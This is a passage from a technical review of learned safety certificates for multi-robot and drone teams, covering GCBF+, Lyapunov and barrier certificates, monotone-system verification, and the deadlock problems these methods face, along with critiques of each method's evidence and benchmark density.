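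The most demanding assumption is that the derivative condition holds at every state. Zhang and colleagues train h and the policy on sampled states, and no verifier has checked the result. The check would be a single problem whose size does not depend on the number of drones flying, but it would be very large. A neighbour's input depends on the neighbour's own surroundings, so the condition for one drone involves everything within 2R. In the plane, about 360 drones of the size used in the tests fit into that area without colliding. Each has four variables, so the condition could involve more than 1,400. The largest proofs of convergence by bound propagation covered eight variables. The networks also have up to 256 neurons per hidden layer, compared with 20 or 30 in the spacecraft proofs. Zhang and colleagues call formal verification of their networks "difficult, if not impossible".

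Even the requirement that influence vanish at distance R holds only approximately. The trained network gives each neighbour an *attention weight* using a softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to one, so they can approach zero but never reach it. Zhang and colleagues plot the weights from several runs and find that they do approach zero near R, although the training does not explicitly require this. The value of h still jumps slightly whenever a neighbour enters or leaves this range, and the theorem does not allow for jumps. It looks easy to fix this by multiplying each neighbour's contribution by a factor such as (1 − d²/R²)², without rescaling afterwards, so that the influence vanishes exactly at R, but the derivative condition would still be unverified.

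### Reaching the goal

If every drone hovers, dh/dt is zero and the condition holds wherever h ≥ 0, so the team is safe under the theorem even though no drone moves toward its goal. Zhang and colleagues include reaching the goal in their problem statement but leave it to a nominal controller, which the learned policy follows as closely as safety allows.

Two drones can get stuck in the same way as the drone that halted behind the pillar. Suppose they want to swap places, and each flies straight toward its goal at a speed equal to the remaining distance. Their relative position q = pᵢ − pⱼ follows the same equation as a single drone flying toward a target, and the condition |q| ≥ 2r acts as a pillar of radius 2r in its way. If the drones meet exactly head-on, a pairwise filter stops them just short of contact, where they stay forever.

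The topological obstruction therefore applies to teams even without obstacles. The set of collision-free positions for two drones in a plane has a hole, like a plane with a pillar in it, so no continuous controller can bring the pair to its goals from every position in the set. More drones or obstacles add more holes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deadlocks reduce the share of agents that reach their goals. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ as its low-level controller, leaves obstacles out of its scalability analysis for this reason.

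### Adding up Lyapunov functions

Researchers have also proved convergence for some large systems from local conditions. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) learns a separate Lyapunov function Vᵢ for each subsystem of a network, as a function of that subsystem's state alone. Each subsystem must be *input-to-state stable*, meaning that it settles when its neighbours do and their deviations have only a limited effect on it. If the subsystems influence one another weakly enough, the separate functions together prove that the whole network is stable. The method doesn't address collisions, so it cannot by itself certify that vehicles will avoid obstacles.

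The cooperative reach-while-avoid certificates of Zhou and colleagues, from January 2026, are meant to cover both tasks. Their Lyapunov condition lets one robot's function rise temporarily because of its neighbours. For two robots it might be

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

V₁ may rise while V₂ is more than twice V₁. But adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both robots converge. If the coupling terms were 3V₂ and 3V₁, the sum could grow and the proof would fail. For a larger team, the coefficients form a matrix. The proof works if the off-diagonal entries are nonnegative and all eigenvalues have negative real parts, because some weighted sum of the Vᵢ then always falls.

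The barriers follow a similar rule, dhᵢ/dt ≥ Σ μᵢⱼhⱼ, where μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every neighbour j. When one robot's hᵢ reaches zero while the others' values are still nonnegative, the right-hand side is at least zero, so hᵢ cannot fall below zero.

These conditions conflict when there is a pillar. The Lyapunov part guarantees convergence from every starting state, and the training conditions require h to be positive everywhere outside the obstacles. Together, they imply that a continuous controller can bring a robot safely to its target from all around a pillar, which is impossible. Such a certificate can exist for robots among round obstacles only if it covers fewer starting states. The barrier proof also assumes that each h stays smooth as neighbours come and go, but the definition lacks the GCBF's requirement that a neighbour's influence fade out before it leaves.

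The paper's evidence for obstacle avoidance is a simulation in which four robots travel 20 metres in formation past three round obstacles. It reports formal verification results only for *platoons*, lines of vehicles that follow a leader. Training and verifying the certificates with Marabou, the verifier from the spacecraft study, took 37 minutes for platoons of size 3 and two hours for size 6, but timed out for size 30. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the certificates from size 3 for platoons of 30 and 300.

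The theorem the paper cites for extending its result from a small platoon to 300 vehicles doesn't quite support that step. As stated, the theorem transfers certificates from a verified system to one that fits inside it, so from a large platoon to a smaller one. The reverse would be sound if each vehicle reacted only to the one ahead, because the matrix would then be triangular, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal, and adding vehicles of the same kind would introduce no new eigenvalues. In these experiments, however, all vehicles share their states, and the paper does not make this argument. Marabou checked only the small platoon, so the 300-vehicle result needs a further proof.

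### Systems that preserve order

The largest verified system in this field, a network of coupled oscillators based on a power-grid test case, has 13,659 state variables. In November 2026, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* certified it in 13 minutes. This was possible because the system is *monotone*, meaning that if every variable in one state is at least as large as in another, the same is true one time step later.

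A small example shows how much this helps. Suppose heat flows between two machines, and their temperatures above the surroundings, in suitable units, follow

x₁⁺ = 0.8x₁ + 0.1x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.1x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both machines start at temperatures between 0 and 1, and a machine fails at 1.1. From the hottest starting state, (1, 1), the next state is (0.9, 0.9). Every other starting state is no hotter in either variable, so by monotonicity its next state is also at most (0.9, 0.9). Therefore no run ever exceeds 1. Proving this takes only one evaluation, and would still take only one with 1,000 machines.

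In general, the method divides the state space into boxes and trains a barrier that is itself monotone. For each box, it only has to compare the lowest corner with the successor of the highest corner, without searching the interior. The unsafe set must be *upper closed*, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. The paper proves that for such systems a monotone barrier exists exactly when the system is safe.

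The oscillator network needed 13,666 simulator queries, about one per state variable. On a population model, Fossil, the solver-based tool of Edwards and colleagues, succeeded with two state variables but not with three, even after 12 hours. The monotone method handled 2,000 state variables in about a minute. The number of queries grows linearly only if the number of boxes doesn't increase with the dimension, which isn't guaranteed. A traffic example with only two variables needed 103,000 boxes when the method looked just one step ahead.

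Vehicles moving among obstacles don't meet these conditions. The unsafe set is not upper closed, because increasing both coordinates of a position inside a pillar eventually leads out the other side. The set of positions at which two drones collide is not upper closed either. The 1,000-state traffic benchmark models the density of vehicles on stretches of road, not the paths of individual cars. The certificates apply in discrete time and prove safety but not convergence.

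The paper notes that any system can be embedded in a monotone one with more variables. For a drone, the new variables could be the lower and upper limits of a box that contains its position. The unsafe set would then be upper closed, because a box that touches the pillar still touches it after growing. But tracking such boxes from step to step is a form of reachability analysis, and it would produce the same overestimates that made those tubes grow. None of the paper's benchmarks tests this approach on obstacles.

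## Simulations and flight tests with many agents and obstacles

Nobody has verified that the GCBF+ networks satisfy the conditions of the GCBF theorem. The evidence that they keep large teams safe comes from simulations with up to 1,024 agents and flights with up to eight small drones.

### Training with eight agents

Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ on teams of eight agents among eight obstacles. One network represents the barrier h. A second network, the policy, sets each agent's input from what that agent senses. Training repeats four steps:

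1. Simulate the team under the current policy and record what each agent senses.
2. Label each recorded state. It counts as unsafe if the agent is in a collision, and as safe if the agent avoids collisions for the next T time steps. Other states get no label.
3. Take the inputs of the nominal controller, which ignores collisions, and correct them with a safety filter: a single quadratic program for the whole team, using the current h.
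4. Adjust both networks to reduce a loss.

For each agent, the loss is

0.2 Σ max(0.02 − dh/dt − h, 0) + Σ max(0.02 − h, 0) + Σ max(0.02 + h, 0) + η|π − π_f|.

The first sum penalises violations of the barrier condition over all recorded states. The second pushes h to be positive on the safe states, and the third pushes it to be negative on the unsafe ones. The last term, which has a small weight η, pulls the policy π toward the filtered input π_f.

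The look-ahead in step 2 matters because an agent can be clear of everything and still be unable to stop in time. Suppose an agent is 0.3 units from a wall, approaching at 0.8 units per second, and can brake at 1 unit per second squared. It needs 0.32 units to stop, so it will crash. With time steps of 0.03 seconds, a look-ahead of T = 4 steps ends long before the crash and labels the state safe, but a look-ahead of 32 steps detects the crash. In tests with agents that control their acceleration, T = 4 lowered the safety rate, while values from 8 to 32 made little difference. With T = 64, every agent stayed safe and 98% reached their goals.

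The filtered input in the last term is the main change from GCBFv0, the group's earlier method, which pulled the policy toward the nominal controller itself. When that controller heads for a collision, no policy can satisfy both parts of the earlier loss, so the result depends on how the two parts are weighted. With a filtered target the two parts agree, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss can fall to zero. That may be too optimistic in a crowd, because the program in step 3 takes the whole team into account, and its answer for one agent can depend on others that the agent cannot sense.

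Training still estimates dh/dt from two successive values of h, a shortcut the group had criticised in an earlier method. The estimate is reasonable here only because the network gives almost no weight to neighbours near the edge of the sensing range. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, and the finished policy needs 1.5 megabytes on each agent.

### Five kinds of agent

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five models. The first three move in a plane and the last two in three dimensions:

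| Model | State variables per agent | What the policy sets | Width of the area in tests without obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 2 | velocity | 8 |
| Double integrator | 4 | acceleration | 8 |
| Dubins car | 4 | turning rate and acceleration | 16 |
| Linear drone | 6 | acceleration command | 4 |
| Crazyflie drone | 12 | reference velocity and yaw rate | 4 |

Lengths are in the simulator's own units. Every agent has a radius of 0.05 and senses others within 0.5. A run lasts 4,096 steps, or about two minutes at 0.03 seconds per step. The group tested three separately trained policies on 32 random sets of starts and goals, for a total of 96 runs per setting.

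They compared GCBF+ with four kinds of controller:

- GCBFv0, without its original step of refining inputs during operation, which needs communication and ignores motor limits.
- InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards agents for reaching their goals and penalises collisions.
- Model predictive control (MPC), in which each agent plans a few steps ahead and assumes that its neighbours keep their current velocity.
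- Hand-written pairwise barriers, either solved centrally or split equally between the two agents.

The central version became too slow beyond 32 agents. Tests of MPC and the split barriers stopped at 256 agents because a single computer simulated all of them. On a real team, each agent would do its own share of the computation, so the 256-agent limit is weak evidence of how far these methods can scale.

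The first series had no obstacles, and the number of agents rose from 8 to 1,024 in an area of fixed size. GCBF+ had the highest safety rates in the denser settings. Its lead was largest for the two nonlinear models, where its success rate was above 55% and GCBFv0's was below 10%. It beat InforMARL by 44 percentage points on the Dubins car and by 45 on the Crazyflie.

Those gains are large, but the results they are compared with were weak. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000 agents. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would collide within two minutes. All methods did worse on the nonlinear models than on the linear ones. Crowding doesn't explain this, because the Crazyflies flew in the same volume as the linear drones, and the Dubins cars had four times as much room as the double integrators.

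The second series introduced up to 128 obstacles for teams of 256 and 1,024 agents. GCBF+ achieved success rates above 98%, while InforMARL's rates were somewhat lower and those of the other methods were much lower. These tests used only the double integrator and the linear drone, so there is no comparable figure for agents with nonlinear dynamics among obstacles.

### How crowded the tests were

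Both the agents and the obstacles in the second series had plenty of space. The table gives the number of each per unit of area in the plane, and per unit of volume in three dimensions:

| Setting | Width | Agents | Obstacles | Agents per unit | Obstacles per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, training | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plane, largest test without obstacles | 8 | 1,024 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
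| Plane, obstacle test | 16 | 256 | 128 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plane, obstacle test | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Space, training | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Space, largest test without obstacles | 4 | 1,024 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Space, obstacle test | 8 | 256 | 128 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Space, obstacle test | 12 | 1,024 | 128 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

Obstacle density in the tests never exceeds the density used in training. In the planar tests, it equals the training density with 256 agents and falls to a quarter of that with 1,024. In the three-dimensional tests, it is at most a quarter of the training density. The planar obstacles are rectangles with sides between 0.1 and 0.5, so at the highest density they cover about 5% of the area. If they were evenly spaced, the gaps between them would be about eleven times as wide as an agent. The spheres in the three-dimensional tests fill slightly more than 1% of the volume.

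The agents aren't crowded in the planar obstacle tests either. Each has, on average, fewer than one other agent within its sensing range, compared with about twelve in the largest test without obstacles. Since the policy responds only to what is nearby, a larger map at the same density mostly repeats the same local situations. The obstacle tests with 1,024 agents therefore show that the method scales to large teams, but not that it works in cluttered environments.

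These tests are still harder than training in one respect, because trips between random starts and goals get longer as the map grows. A straight path from start to goal would hit about two obstacles in the 256-agent planar test, so most agents there must have gone around at least one. It would hit about one obstacle in the 1,024-agent test. In training, it would hit one about half the time, if the obstacles there were the same size.

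A demanding test would use a nonlinear model and combine sixteen agents per unit of area with obstacles at several times the training density. The paper's tests are all much less demanding than this.

### Rates for agents and rates for teams

All three rates are percentages of individual agents. A success rate of 98% means that about 5 of 256 agents, or 20 of 1,024, either collide or fail to arrive. Someone who flies 256 drones over a crowd wants to know how often all of them succeed, and that rate can be much lower.

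Agents' failures are not independent, since a collision between two agents makes both fail. If they were independent, all 256 agents would succeed with probability 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%. If every failure were part of a colliding pair, and the pairs were independent, about 8% of runs would have no failures. If the whole team always succeeded or failed together, 98% of runs would have no failures. Zhang and colleagues don't report the share of runs without a failure. For a 99% chance that all 256 succeed, independent agents would each need a success rate of 99.996%.

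The reach rate can also mislead, because the simulator lets agents continue after a collision. A controller that flew every agent straight through the others to its goal would score 100%. The reach rate therefore overstates the performance of methods that collide often, and the success rate is the fairer comparison.

### Why safer teams reach fewer goals

As the density of agents increased, the reach rate of GCBF+ fell, while those of InforMARL and MPC stayed close to 100%. Some of that difference comes from agents that reached their goals after colliding, but Zhang and colleagues also attribute it to deadlock. When several agents block one another, which happens more often when there are more agents in the same area, the filter removes almost all of their motion toward the goal. The policy learns to imitate that, and no term in the loss rewards an agent for backing away to let the others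 through.

InforMARL is rewarded for being at the goal, so it can learn to take a detour to get there. However, the collision penalty is only one term in the same reward, and InforMARL's safety rate dropped sharply in dense settings. GCBF+ does not sacrifice goal-reaching for safety in the sparse obstacle tests, but it does in the crowded ones, contrary to the claim in its paper's abstract.

In the double-integrator tests, a hand-written barrier that accounts for acceleration limits kept nearly every agent safe, but few reached their goals. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt designed it to make an agent brake as hard as it can whenever its optimization problem has no solution. GCBF+ shows a similar tradeoff between safety and reaching goals when α, which sets the strictness of its barrier condition, changes. Fewer agents arrived with α = 0.01 and more collided with α = 100, but values between 0.1 and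 10 gave about the same results.

Even agents that reach their goals may take a long time. With 1,024 double integrators, about 90% arrived within ten times as many steps as the nominal controller needed, and the rest took longer or never arrived.

Zhang and colleagues list the lack of cooperation as a limitation, because the agents share a policy but do not negotiate who goes first. They were working on a higher-level planner to break deadlocks. They also note that the networks are difficult to verify and that the method assumes all agents have the same dynamics. The symmetry-based networks of Bousias and colleagues also learn to reach goals by imitating a filtered nominal controller, so there is no obvious reason they would escape deadlock either.

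### Flights with real drones

The group flew Crazyflies, which weigh about 30 grams, in four kinds of trial:

- *Swapping places.* Up to eight drones started in a circle and each flew to the opposite side. Six drones repeated this 32 times without a collision.
- *Swapping among large obstacles.* Six drones succeeded in all eight attempts.
- *Swapping around a moving obstacle.* A person carried a drone on a tripod through the flight area along an arbitrary path, and the others kept clear of it.
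- *Landing on moving robots.* Four drones took off from four wheeled robots that were driving in a circle, and each landed on the robot opposite.

Swapping positions across a circle tests avoidance between agents well because it sends every drone through the same central point. In theory, perfectly symmetric drones could stop there forever, but small differences between real drones probably break the symmetry. The GCBF theorem assumes that obstacles stand still, so it does not cover the moving obstacle. There were also few trials, and even 32 flights without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 9%.

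A laptop ran the policy 50 times a second for all the drones and sent them commands by radio. Base stations around the room supplied the signals for locating the drones. The drones carried no laser sensors, so the group used their known positions to compute what such sensors would have measured. The policy had been trained on double integrators, and its accelerations were converted into target positions and velocities for each drone's standard flight controller. The flights show that this combination works with real motors and delays. They don't test the policy using only what a drone can sense by itself, and they involved eight drones, far fewer than the 1,024 in simulation.

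### Nudging the reference when robots stall

*FORMULA* (Xie, Zhan and Chin, April 2026) combines deadlock detection with a learned barrier for robots that follow a leader in formation. Each robot plans a few steps ahead, with a Lyapunov condition that drives it toward its place in the formation. A small network supplies the barrier, and a quadratic program adjusts the planned input to satisfy it. If a robot stalls, the method shifts its reference position to break the deadlock and plans again.

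The trigger for that shift is the sign of

E = sign(|J − L| + |v|) − sign(J),

where J is the cost of the plan, L measures the barrier violation and v is the robot's speed. The method declares a deadlock when E < 0. As printed, that requires the robot to be at an exact standstill with J exactly equal to L, because the first term is 1 in every other case. Xie and colleagues describe a looser rule, in which the speed is merely small, so their program presumably uses some tolerance.

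The only evidence that the shift prevents deadlock is a single simulated crossing, in which four robots passed through without stalling. The paper does not prove that the shift always works.

The safety rates are also low. Xie and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of time steps at which every robot keeps the required distance, so their figures cannot be compared with those of GCBF+. With the learned barrier, the rate was 86% with two followers, 79% with four and 72% with eight, each from a single run. With eight followers, then, at least one robot was too close to something for more than a quarter of the run. The learned barrier still did better than a hand-written one, which achieved 72%, 64% and 48%. Xie and colleagues nevertheless refer to formal safety guarantees. These guarantees assume that a controller exists that keeps every robot safe and brings it into formation, and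 they depend on a learned barrier that nobody verified.

### Fixed routes leave the question of who goes first

Two other recent methods start by giving every vehicle a fixed route. This settles whether each one passes an obstacle on the left or right, and leaves only the choice of which vehicle goes first.

Choosing which of two robots crosses first is like choosing which side of the pillar to pass. If the robots' paths cross, we can plot the distance one has travelled against the distance the other has travelled. The combinations at which they would collide form a block in the middle of this plane, and the side on which a joint run passes the block determines which robot crosses first. So, as with the pillar, a continuous rule that allows both orders must have at least one starting state from which neither order occurs.

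*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, November 2026) uses fixed routes to solve a different problem. In dense traffic, the optimization program in an ordinary safety filter often has no solution, because its condition covers only the next step. The paper's barrier, like that of So and colleagues for a single vehicle, is instead computed over a fixed manoeuvre, which in this case lasts until every vehicle has stopped. Its value, B, is the smallest spare distance that would occur if all vehicles started braking now and came to a standstill along their routes.

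The filter allows any input that keeps the next value of B at or above (1 − λ)B, for a chosen λ between 0 and 1. B cannot fall while all vehicles brake, so braking always meets this condition and the program has a solution at every step, a property called *recursive feasibility*. To divide the condition between two cars, the method draws a line between their predicted positions at each future step. Each car may use only its own share of the spare distance along the direction that separates them. The cars broadcast their states and routes once per step and need not agree on their inputs.

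Xu and colleagues prove that no vehicle hits another or leaves its lane, whatever the learned policy outputs. The proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate, messages arrive without delay, and the vehicle model is exact. It covers only the sampling instants, which are 0.1 seconds apart. At the speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves 1.4 metres in that time, while the required clearance between cars is 10 centimetres.

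To test the filter, they took ten poorly trained policies and ran them on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, with 16 and 12 vehicles:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Vehicles reaching their exits per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Same distances, but one-step condition | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Condition until standstill | 0 | 1.20 |

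Every collision under a one-step filter came after a step at which the filter's optimization problem had no solution. This strongly supports the warning that a filter's guarantee no longer holds once its optimization problem fails. The new filter took about 13 milliseconds per step.

The theorem does not rule out deadlock, since a roundabout full of permanently stopped cars satisfies all its conditions. A replay of recorded traffic provides evidence against deadlock. The group replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles at the roundabout with simulated ones that entered at the same times and followed the same routes. All the simulated vehicles reached their destinations without a collision, covering a total of 115 kilometres. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mainly because only 2.0% stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. The ride was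 rougher, with about four times as much jerk. The policies were trained with a reward that penalised deadlocks, so the filter accounts for only part of the steady flow. Traffic with pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers remains untested.

### Making indecision unstable

In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (October 2026), Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard proved that their controller keeps robots on fixed paths from deadlocking. The controller is a short set of equations, not a trained network. It is called neuromorphic because its decisions spike and recover like the activity of a nerve cell.

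Each robot has a decision variable z. A positive z makes it go faster than planned and a negative z makes it slow down. Leaving out time constants, z follows

dz/dt = −z + tanh(a · e).

The number e is the robot's evidence about the conflict. It is positive if the robot is on course to enter the crossing first, negative if second, and larger in magnitude when a collision is more likely. The gain a sets how strongly the robot responds. Robots measure one another's positions and velocities but do not communicate.

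Two robots that would arrive at the same moment show how the method works. Both start with z = 0. If one becomes slightly faster, it will arrive slightly earlier, so near the tie e₁ ≈ k(z₁ − z₂) and e₂ ≈ k(z₂ − z₁), where k grows as the conflict becomes more serious. For small values tanh(y) ≈ y, and subtracting one robot's equation from the other's gives

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = (2ak − 1)(z₁ − z₂).

While 2ak is below 1, differences between the robots die out and both keep their planned speeds. Once it exceeds 1, even the smallest difference grows, and one robot speeds up while the other slows down. The state in which neither gives way still exists, as the argument about the block requires, but it is unstable. Filters for single robots can leave stuck points that attract the robot, but this controller is designed so that the undecided state cannot attract the robots when a collision threatens.

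Sinhmar and colleagues extend this to groups of any finite size, in which one robot may be in several conflicts at once. They prove that all robots keep their distance at all times, that a consistent order emerges, and that every conflict clears in finite time. The main assumptions are these:

- Every robot cooperates and uses the same method.
- Changes of speed are enough to resolve each conflict, and robots sense each other early enough to make them.
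- Something breaks an exact tie. Sensor noise or slightly different motors will do.
- Paths do not meet head-on or at very shallow angles.

The last condition follows from the geometry. If two robots must stay a distance d apart and their paths cross at angle θ, they must not both be within d/sin θ of the crossing point at the same time. For d = 0.7 metres, this distance is 0.7 metres at a right angle and 4 metres at 10 degrees. It has no limit when the robots meet head-on, so no order of passing can keep them apart.

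The group simulated 50 random scenarios for each team size of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 32 robots. In all 250 runs, every robot reached its goal and kept its distance, though larger teams took longer to finish. However, the paths crossed at 70 degrees or more, which suits a method that only changes speeds. In two harder scenarios with 15 robots, the controller again had no collisions, while three existing methods had 6 to 16 colliding pairs in one scenario and 15 to 41 in the other.

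Six wheeled robots then drove across a room at about 0.2 metres per second while a motion-capture system supplied their positions. The group ran two trials, placing each robot within 2.5 centimetres of the same starting point both times. One robot crossed first in the first trial and last in the second. The order depended on tiny differences, as the unstable equation predicts, but the robots settled into an order in both trials.

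Neither the theorem nor these trials cover a pillar on a robot's path. The robot cannot get past the pillar by changing speed, so it needs a new path from a separate planner, and the proof applies only once it has one.
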